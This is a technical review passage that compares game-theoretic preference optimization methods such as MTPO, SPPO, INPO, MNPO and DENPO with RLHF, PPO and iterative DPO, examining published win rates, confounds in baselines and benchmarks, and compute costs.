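*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) has the best-matched comparison. Its method, multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO), extends self-play to whole conversations. The policy holds two conversations with a simulated partner, and a preference model compares them once both have ended. The RLHF baseline uses the same training algorithm but replaces this comparison with a reward model's score for the finished conversation. Both versions have a value model, so the baseline is closer to PPO than the one in the summarisation experiments.

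In the main task, the policy plays a teacher explaining a topic to a student with particular learning habits. Both the reward model and the preference model were trained on comparisons of conversation pairs made by Gemini Ultra, then Google's largest model. The researchers tried the same six KL penalties for each method. They also tried several mixing weights for MTPO-$\tau$, a variant that uses Nash-MD's blended opponent.

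| Policy | Judge | MTPO against RLHF | MTPO-$\tau$ against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, three seeds | Flan-T5 XL | 56.7% ± 5.3 | 58.8% ± 3.1 |
| T5-Large (770 million parameters) | Gemini Ultra | Not reported | 71.2% |
| T5-XL (3 billion parameters) | Gemini Ultra | Not reported | 86.1% |

The 86.1% win rate is the highest over reward-model RL in these studies, among comparisons where both methods learned from the same kind of feedback. Gemini Ultra was both the judge and the source of the training labels, so the result shows that MTPO-$\tau$ learned this judge's preferences better than RLHF did. Lang and colleagues argue that this is the right test, because the goal in their environment is to match Gemini's preferences. But the lead is much smaller when the judge is Flan-T5 XL, a smaller model that did not provide the labels, and plain MTPO's lead under that judge is about the size of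 the standard deviation across seeds.

The researchers expected MTPO to win because no explicit reward defines a good lesson. That would favor MTPO if Gemini's preferences were cyclic, but the experiment offers no evidence that they were. MTPO may have won because its preference model was more accurate than the reward model.

Game-theoretic training lost to RLHF when the labels were worse. The researchers also trained single-turn versions, in which Gemini judged which of two possible replies at one point in a conversation would lead to a better lesson. With these labels, RLHF beat Nash-MD in 62.8% of comparisons. When Gemini instead judged the conversations that followed each reply, RLHF still won 56.8%. Lang and colleagues suggest that Nash-MD moved toward the equilibrium of an inaccurate preference model, while RLHF stayed closer to the initial model.

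### A task with a known reward

The second task from Lang and colleagues separates the effect of the learned model from that of the game. The policy plays a car dealer, and the reward is the sale price. Preferences between conversations follow the Bradley-Terry model with that reward, so they cannot form a cycle.

In one condition, training used the true reward, or preferences computed from it. In the other, the researchers generated preference data from the true reward, fitted a reward model and a preference model to the data, and trained on these models. The table gives the average reward over five seeds, with 95% confidence intervals.

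| Training signal | Reward-based RL | MTPO |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, or preferences computed from it | 58.4 ± 0.3 | 57.1 ± 0.2 |
| Learned reward model or preference model | 53.2 ± 0.3 | 58.6 ± 0.3 |

Ordinary RL does slightly better than MTPO when the signal is exact. The intervals don't overlap, although Lang and colleagues describe the two methods as equally good. MTPO leads by 5.4 with learned models, so its lead depends on those models. The lead cannot come from representing cycles, because there are none. The researchers suggest that preference models may generalise better than Bradley-Terry reward models.

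But accuracy can't be the full explanation, because MTPO earned more with the learned preference model than with the exact preferences that model was trained to predict. A possible reason is that the learned model gives less extreme probabilities. When one sale price is far above another, the exact preference is close to 0 or 1, and small improvements barely change it. The scaling of the signal can evidently change the result by more than the two methods differ under exact feedback.

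### Simulated control tasks

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) tested a self-play method called SPO on continuous control, in which a policy repeatedly chooses actions in a simulated physical system. SPO samples several trajectories (sequences of states and actions), has a preference oracle compare each pair, and uses each trajectory's win rate as its reward. Like SPPO, SPO stands for Self-Play Preference Optimization, but it uses ordinary reinforcement learning instead of regression.

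The baseline repeatedly fitted a reward model to new comparisons and trained on it. The researchers compared the two under four kinds of preferences:

- **Transitive.** A single reward determines every preference. SPO needed fewer samples than the baseline to learn.
- **Noisy.** The oracle sometimes reverses the preference implied by the true reward. The two methods performed about equally well.
- **Non-Markovian.** The oracle favours high reward over the first three quarters of a trajectory, as long as the return in the last quarter stays below a threshold. A reward that depends only on the current state and action can't express this, but SPO learned it.
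- **Intransitive.** The oracle pools groups with different preferences, which creates a cycle. SPO consistently found the equilibrium, while the baseline always settled on a single behaviour.

The intransitive case confirms the theory in a setting built to contain preference cycles. The non-Markovian case matters less for language models, because a reward model for text normally scores the response as a whole.

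When preferences are transitive, the equilibrium is the policy with the highest reward, as Swamy and colleagues point out, so SPO's faster learning there has nothing to do with cycles. SPO learned directly from the oracle's comparisons, while the baseline first had to fit a reward model to them, which takes data and introduces errors. A developer who relies on human labels can't ask people to compare new responses at every training step, so they have to learn a preference model first, which removes much of SPO's advantage. The advantage would remain if the oracle were an LLM judge and the developer could afford the calls.

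### PPO and GRPO

None of the language-model experiments used the algorithms a developer would normally choose for reward-model RLHF. The RLHF comparison runs in the summarisation experiments multiply each gradient by the raw reward minus a KL penalty, at least in the published formula. A Bradley-Terry reward has an arbitrary zero point, so if all the scores are high, each update pushes up the probability of the sampled response, and the policy learns only from differences in the size of these pushes. This adds noise without changing the average gradient. Nash-MD's baseline of one half reduces this noise, as PPO's value model or GRPO's group average would for a scalar reward.

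No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare a Nash-based method with well-tuned PPO or GRPO on the same preference labels. The GRPO experiments in *Voting with the Graph* come close, because rewarding a response for its win rate within its group amounts to self-play. But the signal in those experiments came from a prompted LLM judge, so they did not compare a reward model with a preference model trained on the same labels. The published leads over reward-model RL therefore come from comparisons with weaker baselines than a developer would use.

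### Where a gain could come from

A Nash-based method can beat an alternative because its preference model is better than a reward model, because it aims for an equilibrium, or because it trains on fresh responses from the current policy. The experiments by Calandriello and colleagues are the most useful for distinguishing these reasons, because five of the six methods they tested share a preference model.

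| Comparison | Different learned model? | Different objective? | Win rate of the first method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO against reward-model RL | Yes | No, both assume a scalar reward | 72.7% |
| Nash-MD against reward-model RL | Yes | Yes | 72.9% |
| Nash-MD against online DPO | No | Yes | 48.0% |
| Online IPO against online DPO | No | Yes | 60.8% |
| Online IPO against Nash-MD | No | No, both seek a penalised equilibrium | 62.1% |

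All the methods in the table train on fresh responses, so online sampling can't explain any of these results, though it does explain why game-theoretic methods beat DPO trained on a fixed dataset. Calandriello and colleagues found that online IPO and online DPO both did much better than their offline versions. They note that their setting strongly favours online training because the initial model could already write good summaries.

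Aiming for an equilibrium wasn't necessary to beat the baseline, since online DPO did as well against it as Nash-MD did. Online IPO beat online DPO, but it beat Nash-MD, which also seeks an equilibrium, by about the same margin.

The difference between IPO and DPO is smaller than it appears from their objectives. Calandriello and colleagues prove that with two possible responses, the online versions of IPO and DPO settle at different policies unless people are evenly split. Online IPO settles at the penalised equilibrium and online DPO at the ordinary RLHF optimum. As the earlier two-response example showed, these can be nearly the same if the penalties are chosen suitably. The penalties that worked best here were 1 for IPO and 5 for DPO. If 60% of people prefer the first response, its log-probability gap over the second, relative to the initial model, settles at 0.10 for IPO and 0.08 for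 DPO. If 90% do, the gaps are 0.40 and 0.44. At least in this simple case, the two tuned methods would therefore settle at nearly the same policy. Online IPO's lead over online DPO is more likely due to how the two losses behave during training than to the policies they would eventually reach.

The main remaining explanations for the lead over reward-model RL are the preference model and uneven tuning. The car-dealer task supports the preference model explanation, because MTPO's advantage appeared only with learned models. The jump in Nash-MD's win rate between the two summarisation papers supports uneven tuning. The available results don't show how much each contributed.

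### An experiment to separate them

A cleaner experiment would use one loss for every method and change only the score it learns from. For two responses $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt, let the loss be

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')} - \frac{s(y) - s(y')}{\tau}\right)^2$$

If training reaches the minimum, the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(s(y)/\tau)$. Setting $s$ to the reward gives the ordinary RLHF optimum, and setting it to the win rate against the current policy gives the penalised equilibrium.

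The researchers would fit a reward model and a preference model of the same size to the same labels, then vary three things:

- **The learned model.** Win rates come either from the preference model or from the logistic function of the difference between two rewards.
- **The opponent.** Responses compete either against a fixed set of responses or against new ones from the current policy. The fixed set should come from a strong model, so that the training signal doesn't run out as it probably did for the best-response policy.
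- **The training responses.** The pairs in the loss come either from the current policy or from a set that the initial model wrote before training.

This gives eight combinations. Further runs would use the reward itself as $s$, and PPO and GRPO on the same reward model would be strong baselines. Every method should get the same number of penalty settings, checkpoints and training steps, and the researchers should select among each method's policies by testing them against a common opponent that isn't one of the baselines. Rewards and win rates have different scales, so the researchers should compare policies at equal KL divergence from the initial model rather than at equal $\tau$.

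The judges should be people, or a language model that played no part in the labelling. Repeated runs are essential. If win rates vary by about 3 points between pairs of runs, as they did for several methods in the second summarisation paper, reliably detecting a 3-point advantage takes around ten independent pairs.

If the preference model helps equally against a fixed opponent and against the current policy, a developer can use it without seeking an equilibrium. If competing against the current policy helps equally with a preference model and a reward model, the benefit comes from keeping the comparisons close rather than from handling cyclic preferences, because win rates computed from rewards can't form cycles. It would support the game-theoretic argument if competing against the current policy helped more with the preference model than with the reward model.

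## Comparisons with iterative DPO

Iterative DPO is a more demanding baseline than reinforcement learning with a plain policy gradient. Like SPPO and INPO, it trains on fresh responses from the current policy, and it can use the same preference oracle and the same pairs. A developer who already runs iterative DPO could switch to either method by changing little more than the loss function, so the practical question is how much the new loss improves the model.

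### The published results

Most of the evidence comes from four papers. Wu and colleagues compare SPPO with iterative DPO. *S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) modifies SPPO so that it learns less from pairs of responses with nearly the same meaning. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which is by a different group from the SPPO paper, compares its method, MNPO, with DPO, SPPO and INPO. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends INPO to create DENPO, and compares it with INPO and XPO. XPO is a form of iterative DPO with an extra term that pushes the policy away from responses the initial model already writes.

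DNO is missing from the tables below because its practical algorithm trains with the DPO loss, which leaves no separate method to compare.

| Methods | Starting model | Prompts | Rounds | Preference oracle | DPO baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | About 20,000 per round | 3 | PairRM, which compares pairs | Own version, tuned, and a model released by Snorkel |
| S-SPPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | About 20,000 per round | 3 | PairRM | Same figures as in the SPPO paper |
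| SPPO, INPO, MNPO | Gemma-2-9B-it | Dataset of about 60,000 | 3 | ArmoRM, a scalar reward model | Standard DPO, apparently on fixed data |
| INPO, DENPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20,000 per round | 3 | Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar reward model | XPO, with one setting |

The next table gives the final scores, with length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval 2. The judges differ between papers, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

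| Method and baseline | AlpacaEval 2, baseline | AlpacaEval 2, method | Arena-Hard, baseline | Arena-Hard, method | MT-Bench, baseline | MT-Bench, method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, own iterative DPO | 22.30 | 28.53 | Not reported | 23.3 | 7.09 | 7.59 |
| SPPO, Snorkel's iterative DPO | 26.39 | 28.53 | 20.7 | 23.3 | 7.58 | 7.59 |
| S-SPPO, Snorkel's iterative DPO | 26.39 | 30.84 | 20.7 | 23.9 | 7.58 | 7.66 |
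| SPPO on Gemma, DPO | 54.35 | 55.97 | 45.63 | 43.89 | 6.87 | 6.86 |
| INPO on Gemma, DPO | 54.35 | 56.09 | 45.63 | 48.03 | 6.87 | 6.95 |
| MNPO on Gemma, DPO | 54.35 | 57.27 | 45.63 | 52.26 | 6.87 | 7.03 |
| INPO on Llama, XPO | 40.75 | 45.81 | 45.33 | 50.83 | 6.91 | 6.99 |
| DENPO on Llama, XPO | 40.75 | 47.93 | 45.33 | 55.10 | 6.91 | 7.04 |

The Nash-based method is ahead in nearly every comparison, but the baselines vary a lot in quality. Chen and colleagues write that they implemented iterative DPO themselves, yet every DPO score they report is identical to the one in the SPPO paper. Wu, Huang and colleagues classify DPO as an offline method and don't describe sampling new responses for it, so part of MNPO's lead may come from training on new responses. They also searched over five step sizes and up to six values for each of two other weights for MNPO, but describe no search for DPO.

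### SPPO and two versions of iterative DPO

The SPPO paper has the best-matched comparison. Wu and colleagues trained their own iterative DPO baseline with the same starting model, prompts and rule for choosing pairs as SPPO. They chose hyperparameters for both methods by PairRM win rate on held-out prompts. After three rounds, SPPO led by 6.2 points in length-controlled win rate and 7.6 in raw win rate. Average answer length was almost the same for the two policies (2,163 and 2,189 characters), so length doesn't explain this lead.

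SPPO's lead over DPO was only 1.0 point after the first round and 2.7 after the second. It widened in the third round partly because DPO's score fell from 24.2% to 22.3%, even though PairRM preferred the third-round DPO policy to the second-round one. DPO had probably started to exploit PairRM's flaws. Comparing each method's best round instead of its last reduces SPPO's lead to 4.3 points.

Snorkel also trained its model with three rounds of iterative DPO from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, using the same division of prompts and PairRM as the oracle. The model scores 26.4%, 4.1 points above the baseline that Wu and colleagues trained and 2.1 points below SPPO. The gap between the two implementations of iterative DPO is therefore almost twice the gap between SPPO and the better of the two. Snorkel's answers are also longer, at 2,736 characters. On the raw win rate, which doesn't penalise that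 length, SPPO leads by only 0.8 points.

Other tests give a mixed picture:

- When PairRM picks the best of 16 answers from each model, the raw win rates are 34.9% for both.
- On six academic benchmarks, SPPO averages 66.40 and Snorkel's model 66.31.
- On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that is one of the six, SPPO scores 42.7%, compared with 41.9% for the starting model, 36.8% for Snorkel's model and 32.3% for the other DPO baseline.
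- On MMLU, a test of general knowledge and also one of the six, Snorkel's model leads SPPO by 60.8% to 58.5%.

The GSM8K result is some of the best evidence for SPPO. Both DPO models lost mathematical ability that SPPO kept, which suggests that SPPO damaged the starting model less, at least in math.

Wu and colleagues also let PairRM judge the policies against each other. This test is closer to what the theory promises, because PairRM's preferences define the game. SPPO beat iterative DPO in every round, but iterative IPO beat SPPO in the last one. Wu and colleagues attribute this to IPO exploiting PairRM's bias towards long answers, which is plausible because IPO's answers averaged 2,760 characters. But then a policy can do better in the game by becoming a worse assistant, and SPPO's higher GPT-4 scores can't be a result of playing the game better. (The paper's text credits IPO with a length-controlled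 win rate of 25.45%, but the highest figure in its table is 23.78%.)

### INPO and DENPO against XPO

Nan and colleagues trained every configuration three times, so their comparison is the most useful for judging noise. INPO with its default step size beat XPO by 5.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, by 6.6 with GPT-4o mini, and by 5.5 on Arena-Hard. The standard errors, calculated from the reported variation between runs, are about 0.5, 0.9 and 1.8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain these differences.

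However, XPO isn't plain iterative DPO. Its standard form compares a response from the current policy with one from the initial model. As the policy improves, it wins more of these comparisons and learns less from them. Munos and colleagues may have seen the same problem when they trained a policy only against the initial model. INPO takes both responses from the current policy, so its lead over XPO may come from better-matched pairs rather than its loss function. Nan and colleagues also tried four step sizes for INPO and DENPO but don't describe doing the same for XPO.

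DENPO's lead over INPO depends on the step size. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across the three training runs, with GPT-4 Turbo as the AlpacaEval 2 judge.

| Step size $\eta$ | AlpacaEval 2, INPO | AlpacaEval 2, DENPO | Arena-Hard, INPO | Arena-Hard, DENPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 133 | 45.8 ± 0.5 | 44.3 ± 0.8 | 50.8 ± 1.9 | 50.7 ± 2.1 |
| 267 | 44.2 ± 1.8 | 45.5 ± 0.9 | 48.6 ± 2.0 | 53.1 ± 2.2 |
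| 533 | 39.6 ± 1.8 | 47.5 ± 2.1 | 38.7 ± 2.4 | 51.4 ± 3.0 |
| 1,067 | 26.8 ± 1.6 | 47.9 ± 1.5 | 17.7 ± 5.4 | 55.1 ± 2.2 |

At INPO's default setting of 133, INPO matches or slightly beats DENPO. When each method uses its best setting, DENPO leads by 2.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.3 on Arena-Hard, with standard errors of about 0.9 and 1.6. But INPO did best at the smallest step size tested, and its scores were still rising as the step size fell, so a smaller one might have done better. DENPO did best at the largest step size tested, so it may also have had room to improve.

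INPO's Arena-Hard score varies by 33 points across these settings. When each method is at its best reported setting, the differences between methods in the four papers are all much smaller than that, so it matters a lot whether the researchers tuned a baseline or left it at one setting.

### Which oracle supplied the comparisons

A scalar reward model can't produce a preference cycle, whatever algorithm learns from it. ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward-V2 each give a response a single score, and the response with the higher score wins. The gains of INPO, MNPO and DENPO in the tables above therefore can't come from representing cycles, even though both papers motivate their methods by noting that human preferences can be non-transitive.

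With a scalar oracle, even the goal of training is much the same as in reward maximisation, apart from the effect of the KL penalty. When the higher score always wins, a response's win rate is the share of the current policy's responses that it outscores. The equilibrium under the KL penalty therefore depends on the order of the scores but not on the gaps between them, whereas the ordinary RLHF optimum depends on both. This is no advantage over iterative DPO, which also trains only on which response won.

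Wu, Huang and colleagues also tested a version of MNPO that trains three policies together, each with a different scalar reward model. It scored between 56.0% and 59.6% on AlpacaEval 2, depending on the reward model, compared with 57.3% for the ordinary version. Each policy learns only from its own reward model, so this version never takes a majority vote among the three models, which could produce cyclic preferences.

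PairRM compares two responses directly, and its preferences can be cyclic, so SPPO's lead over iterative DPO could in principle depend on cycles. Wu and colleagues tested a version of SPPO that estimated win rates from only the selected pair, and the results suggest that the lead mostly doesn't depend on them. A cycle needs at least three responses, so the targets in this version can't contain one. This version still used PairRM's scores for all five responses to choose the training pair, but the DPO baseline chose its pairs the same way.

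After three rounds, this version kept 6.0 points of SPPO's 6.2-point length-controlled lead over the matched DPO baseline. It kept 4.8 points of the 7.6-point lead in raw win rate. Its answers were about 200 characters shorter than the full version's, which may explain much of the difference between the two measures. So nearly all of the length-controlled lead must come from something other than cycles in the win rates.

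### What else could produce the gains

SPPO and iterative DPO used the same rule for choosing pairs and differ mainly in their loss functions, so the loss is an obvious candidate for explaining the difference in results. A likely reason is that SPPO gives more weight to pairs where PairRM strongly prefers one response. SPPO also treats each response separately, which may help. Its finite targets can't be the reason, since the policy never gets near them.

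S-SPPO supports the idea that the weighting matters. Chen and colleagues found that PairRM often gives extreme win probabilities for pairs of responses that mean almost the same thing. They measured similarity with a separate text-embedding model and moved the estimated win rate towards one half for similar pairs. For example, an estimated win rate of 0.9 for a pair with similarity 0.8 becomes $0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.58$. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this correction raised the length-controlled win rate from 44.8% to 46.2%. A second change, which keeps the network's internal representations of the two responses apart, raised it to 47.5%. Neither change helps the policy represent cycles, and a developer could also reduce the weight of similar pairs in DPO.

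Regularisation is another candidate, and MNPO shows its effect fairly directly. Despite the name, the additional players in the main version of MNPO never write a response for the preference oracle to judge. They are earlier versions of the policy, and they enter the loss only as reference models. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the loss compares

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi(y_r)} - \sum_j \lambda_j \log\frac{\pi_{t-j}(y_c)}{\pi_{t-j}(y_r)}$$

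with a target gap, where $\lambda_j$ is the weight on the policy from $j$ rounds earlier. Adding a player therefore means adding another old checkpoint to the blend that holds the policy back. INPO, which blends the initial and current models, counts as a three-player method in this scheme.

Wu, Huang and colleagues report AlpacaEval 2 scores of 53.3% with one player, 54.3% with two, 57.3% with three and 57.4% with four. The two-player version is level with their DPO baseline, so the gain appears only when a second checkpoint is added to the reference. Blending checkpoints doesn't require a game, so an obvious experiment would be to use the same blend as the reference policy in iterative DPO.

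DENPO adds regularisation and exploration. Its loss has a term that raises the probability of the policy's own recent responses, which keeps each update close to the current policy. DENPO also samples some responses from an adversary, which approximates a policy that would produce the comparisons whose outcomes are most uncertain given the data so far. This is meant to find good responses that the current policy would rarely write, since the preference oracle can only favour responses that have been sampled.

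Nan and colleagues prove that INPO can fail for this reason. In their constructed example, INPO stays far from the equilibrium while the number of samples is much smaller than $e^{1/(4\beta)}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. At the default $\beta = 0.0025$, $e^{1/(4\beta)}$ is about $10^{43}$. INPO still improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 17 points on AlpacaEval 2 in three rounds at that setting, so ordinary prompts must be far easier than the worst case.

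The experiments fit regularisation better than exploration as the explanation for DENPO's advantage. If exploration were the main benefit, DENPO should also lead at the default step size, but it doesn't. Its advantage appears at large step sizes, where INPO breaks down and DENPO stays stable. This isn't conclusive, because INPO chose its pairs from eight responses per prompt, while DENPO used only two. DENPO's exploration may have made up for weaker pairs.

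### Reruns by other groups

Wu, Huang and colleagues ran SPPO, INPO, DPO and SimPO (a relative of DPO that needs no reference model) on the same starting model. Their comparison of these older methods is useful because researchers who propose a new method have a reason to make it look good, but less reason to favor one older method over another.

INPO ranks first on both benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2 it is followed by SPPO, SimPO and DPO, with 1.7 points between first and last. On Arena-Hard it is followed by DPO, SimPO and SPPO, with 4.1 points between first and last. SPPO led iterative DPO by 6.2 points in its own paper, but here it leads DPO by only 1.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 and trails it by 1.7 on Arena-Hard, where it also scores 1.1 points below the model it started from. This isn't an exact replication, because the starting model, preference oracle and judge all differ from those in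 the SPPO paper. But a general advantage over DPO should have persisted despite those differences, especially since this DPO baseline seems to have lacked fresh responses.

INPO does better when outside researchers test it. It beat DPO on all three benchmarks in this experiment, by 1.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, 2.4 on Arena-Hard and 0.08 on MT-Bench. In Nan and colleagues' experiments, it beat XPO by larger margins on the first two and by the same 0.08 on MT-Bench. Neither baseline was plain iterative DPO with the same pairs, which is the comparison a developer would most want.

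The closest thing to a comparison with iterative DPO is the summarisation experiment by Calandriello and colleagues, in which Nash-MD performed about as well as online DPO, and online IPO beat both.

### What the benchmarks can distinguish

Most of the leads over DPO are between one and six points, which is small enough for several weaknesses of the benchmarks to matter.

Length control adjusts for only one of the ways a policy can appeal to a judge, and these papers apply it only to AlpacaEval 2. MNPO's largest lead is on Arena-Hard, where Wu, Huang and colleagues report the ordinary win rate without answer lengths. Their results also suggest that AlpacaEval 2 scores depend heavily on style. Gemma-2-9B-it scores 50.2% on that benchmark before any further training, compared with 29.4% for Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger and generally more capable model. On Arena-Hard, the larger model leads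 by 59.2% to 45.0%.

The choice of judge can change the size of a lead by several points. Wu, Huang and colleagues repeated part of their evaluation with three OpenAI models as judges. The scores closely match their AlpacaEval 2 results:

| Judge | DPO | INPO | MNPO | INPO's lead over DPO | MNPO's lead over INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.3 ± 1.3 | 49.3 ± 1.0 | 54.1 ± 1.6 | 1.0 | 4.8 |
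| GPT-4.1 | 43.9 ± 0.5 | 47.8 ± 0.1 | 49.2 ± 0.1 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.0 ± 0.3 | 56.2 ± 0.1 | 57.2 ± 0.1 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

All three judges rank the methods in the same order. But with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, nearly all of the improvement over DPO comes from MNPO, while with GPT-4.1, most of it comes from INPO.

Chen and colleagues found an even larger shift when they re-evaluated the released SPPO model. With a different version of the AlpacaEval 2 judge and newly sampled answers, its length-controlled win rate was 34.9% instead of 28.5%. The 6.4-point difference is three times SPPO's lead over Snorkel's model. Comparing a score from one paper with a baseline from another is therefore unreliable, but the first half of the S-SPPO results table compares scores for newly generated S-SPPO answers with SPPO scores published two years earlier. With the Mistral model, S-SPPO leads SPPO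 by 2.3 points in that comparison, but by 1.2 points when Chen and colleagues evaluated both models.

A judge may also have similar preferences to the preference oracle. In the DNO experiments, GPT-4 scored the training responses, so a benchmark with a GPT-4 judge would partly measure how well the policy learned GPT-4's preferences. Skywork-Reward-V2 has a weaker link to LLM judges, which helped label its training data. This overlap raises the scores of every method that uses the same oracle, but it may still favour the method that fits the oracle most closely, whether or not people would prefer its answers.

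The test sets are small. The standard error is up to 1.6 points for a raw win rate near 30% on AlpacaEval 2's 805 instructions, and about 1.9 points for a score near 23% on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts. Comparing two models on the same prompts reduces the error somewhat. Chen and colleagues describe a fall in SPPO's Arena-Hard score from 31.0 to 29.8 as a "severe performance collapse", but the difference amounts to about six prompts.

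The problem is worse on some of the academic tests. Wu, Huang and colleagues cite MNPO's score of 3.33% on a 2024 mathematics competition, where the baselines scored zero, as evidence of superior mathematical reasoning. The competition has 30 problems, so MNPO solved one. Its lead over DPO on a coding test of 164 problems is three problems.

The most serious problem is the lack of repeated training runs. The SPPO and S-SPPO papers give one result for each round. Wu, Huang and colleagues report three runs in the comparison of judges, but these were probably repeated evaluations of the same policies, because the starting model, which they didn't train, has a standard deviation similar to those of the trained models. Repeated evaluations don't measure how much results would differ between training runs.

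Nan and colleagues trained each method three times, which gives a rough idea of the missing run-to-run variation. At settings where training was stable, the standard deviation between runs was around 1 point on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4 Turbo and around 2 on Arena-Hard. If other experiments vary as much, single runs of two equally good methods would often differ by up to 3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 5 or 6 on Arena-Hard. SPPO's lead over its matched DPO baseline is larger than that, but its lead over Snorkel's model is within that range, as are INPO's leads over DPO on Gemma, S-SPPO's leads over SPPO, and MNPO's 4.2-point lead over INPO on Arena-Hard.

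### Prompt difficulty

Changing the training data can produce differences of the same size without changing the loss. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied which prompts are worth training on. They sampled ten responses to each of about 61,000 UltraFeedback prompts, scored them with a scalar reward model, and treated a low average score as a sign that the prompt was difficult for the policy. They then trained policies with DPO on the best and worst of five new responses per prompt.

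Training on only the easiest 30% of prompts gave better results than training on all of them:

| Starting model | Prompts | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | All | 34.4 | 36.5 | 38.8 |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | Random 30% | 33.5 | 35.5 | 34.1 |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | Easiest 30% | 38.9 | 45.8 | 40.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | All | 29.2 | 29.9 | 21.2 |
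| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Random 30% | 27.9 | 38.0 | 20.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Easiest 30% | 31.4 | 39.0 | 23.1 |

With the Mistral model, dropping the harder prompts adds 2.2 points to the length-controlled win rate, about the same as SPPO's lead over Snorkel's model from the same starting point. The true benefit may be smaller, because Xiao and colleagues report the improvement on AlpacaEval 2, the same benchmark on which they had tried several proportions with the Tulu model and found that 30% scored highest.

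The effect also depends on the policy. Tulu reached a length-controlled win rate of 24.2% when trained on the hardest quarter of prompts, compared with an average of 29.5% for equally large samples of easier prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a stronger model, the figures were 34.3% and 34.8%. A filter that helps one method on one model may therefore do nothing on another, and a comparison of losses needs to use the same filter for both. In Nan and colleagues' experiments, INPO and XPO kept only the 70% of pairs with the largest reward gaps, while DENPO trained on every prompt.

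The preference oracle is another such choice. Xiao and colleagues used a reward model with 8 billion parameters, twenty times as many as PairRM. One round of ordinary DPO on all the prompts raised the win rate of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 to 29.2%, slightly above the 28.5% that SPPO reached after three rounds with PairRM. Scores from separate papers are a weak basis for comparison, but the two groups measured nearly the same win rate for the starting model (17.6% and 17.1%). A developer with a small preference model may well gain more from improving the oracle than from improving the loss.

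## What the extra samples and comparisons cost

Replacing the DPO loss with SPPO's or INPO's adds almost no computation in itself. The extra computation comes mainly from generating more responses to each prompt and running the preference oracle on them more often.

### Work per prompt

The table shows the work for one prompt. It uses the sample sizes from the SPPO and INPO experiments, and eight responses each for GRPO and iterative DPO. A scoring pass is a forward pass over a finished response with no update, for example to find its probability under the reference policy. A training pass is a forward and a backward pass.

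| Method | Responses generated | Oracle calls | Scoring passes | Training passes | Models in memory during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 score | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| GRPO | 8 | 8 scores | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Iterative DPO | 8 | 8 scores | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Nash-MD | 2 | 1 comparison | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| SPPO | 5 | 10 comparisons | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| INPO | 8 | 10 comparisons | 4 | 2 | 3 |

PPO needs two training passes because it trains the value model as well as the policy. A trainer that reuses each batch four times would need eight passes.

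INPO's knockout among eight responses takes seven comparisons to find the winner. Finding the overall loser takes three more, among the four responses that lost in the first round. The total of ten matches the number of queries per prompt that Nan and colleagues list for INPO.

PPO needs more memory than you would expect from its number of models, because it trains two of the four. Training an 8-billion-parameter model with Adam, the usual optimizer, takes about 128 GB for weights, gradients and optimizer state, while a frozen copy takes 16 GB. If every model is this size, PPO needs about 288 GB, compared with 160 GB for GRPO or Nash-MD.

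Iterative DPO, SPPO and INPO generate, judge and train in separate phases, so the oracle doesn't have to share memory with the policy. The trainer can also store the reference log-probabilities in advance and unload the reference models. This simplicity is useful in itself, since Wu and colleagues note that PPO takes more effort to run stably on large language models.

### Nash-MD's blended opponent

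PPO and GRPO also keep a reference model, but they run it only on finished responses, whose tokens it can process in parallel. Nash-MD's opponent needs the reference model during generation. Each token comes from the averaged logits of the policy and the reference model, so neither model can start on the next token until both have finished the current one.

Writing the opponent's response therefore takes about twice the computation of an ordinary response, and each model needs its own cache of intermediate results. These requirements are the same whether the initial model's weight in the blend is 12.5% or 50%. Most generation software is also designed to serve one model at a time, so the developer has to modify it.

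INPO gets a similar pull towards the initial model with less compute. Its loss includes the blend of the initial and current models, so both models only have to score finished responses.

### How pairwise judging grows

Scoring $G$ responses with a reward model takes $G$ calls. Comparing every pair with a judge takes $G(G-1)/2$ calls, or twice that if each pair is compared in both orders.

| Responses | Reward-model calls | All pairs, one order | All pairs, both orders | Knockout for winner and loser |
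|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 56 | 10 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 240 | 22 |

A pairwise judge also processes more tokens per call than a reward model, because it takes in two responses instead of one. With a 200-token prompt and 400-token responses, each call is 1,000 tokens for the judge and 600 for the reward model. Scoring eight responses takes 4,800 tokens with the reward model, while comparing all 28 pairs takes 28,000 with the judge. Judging each pair twice in each order, as Xu and colleagues did when they compared whole models, would raise the judge's total to 112,000.

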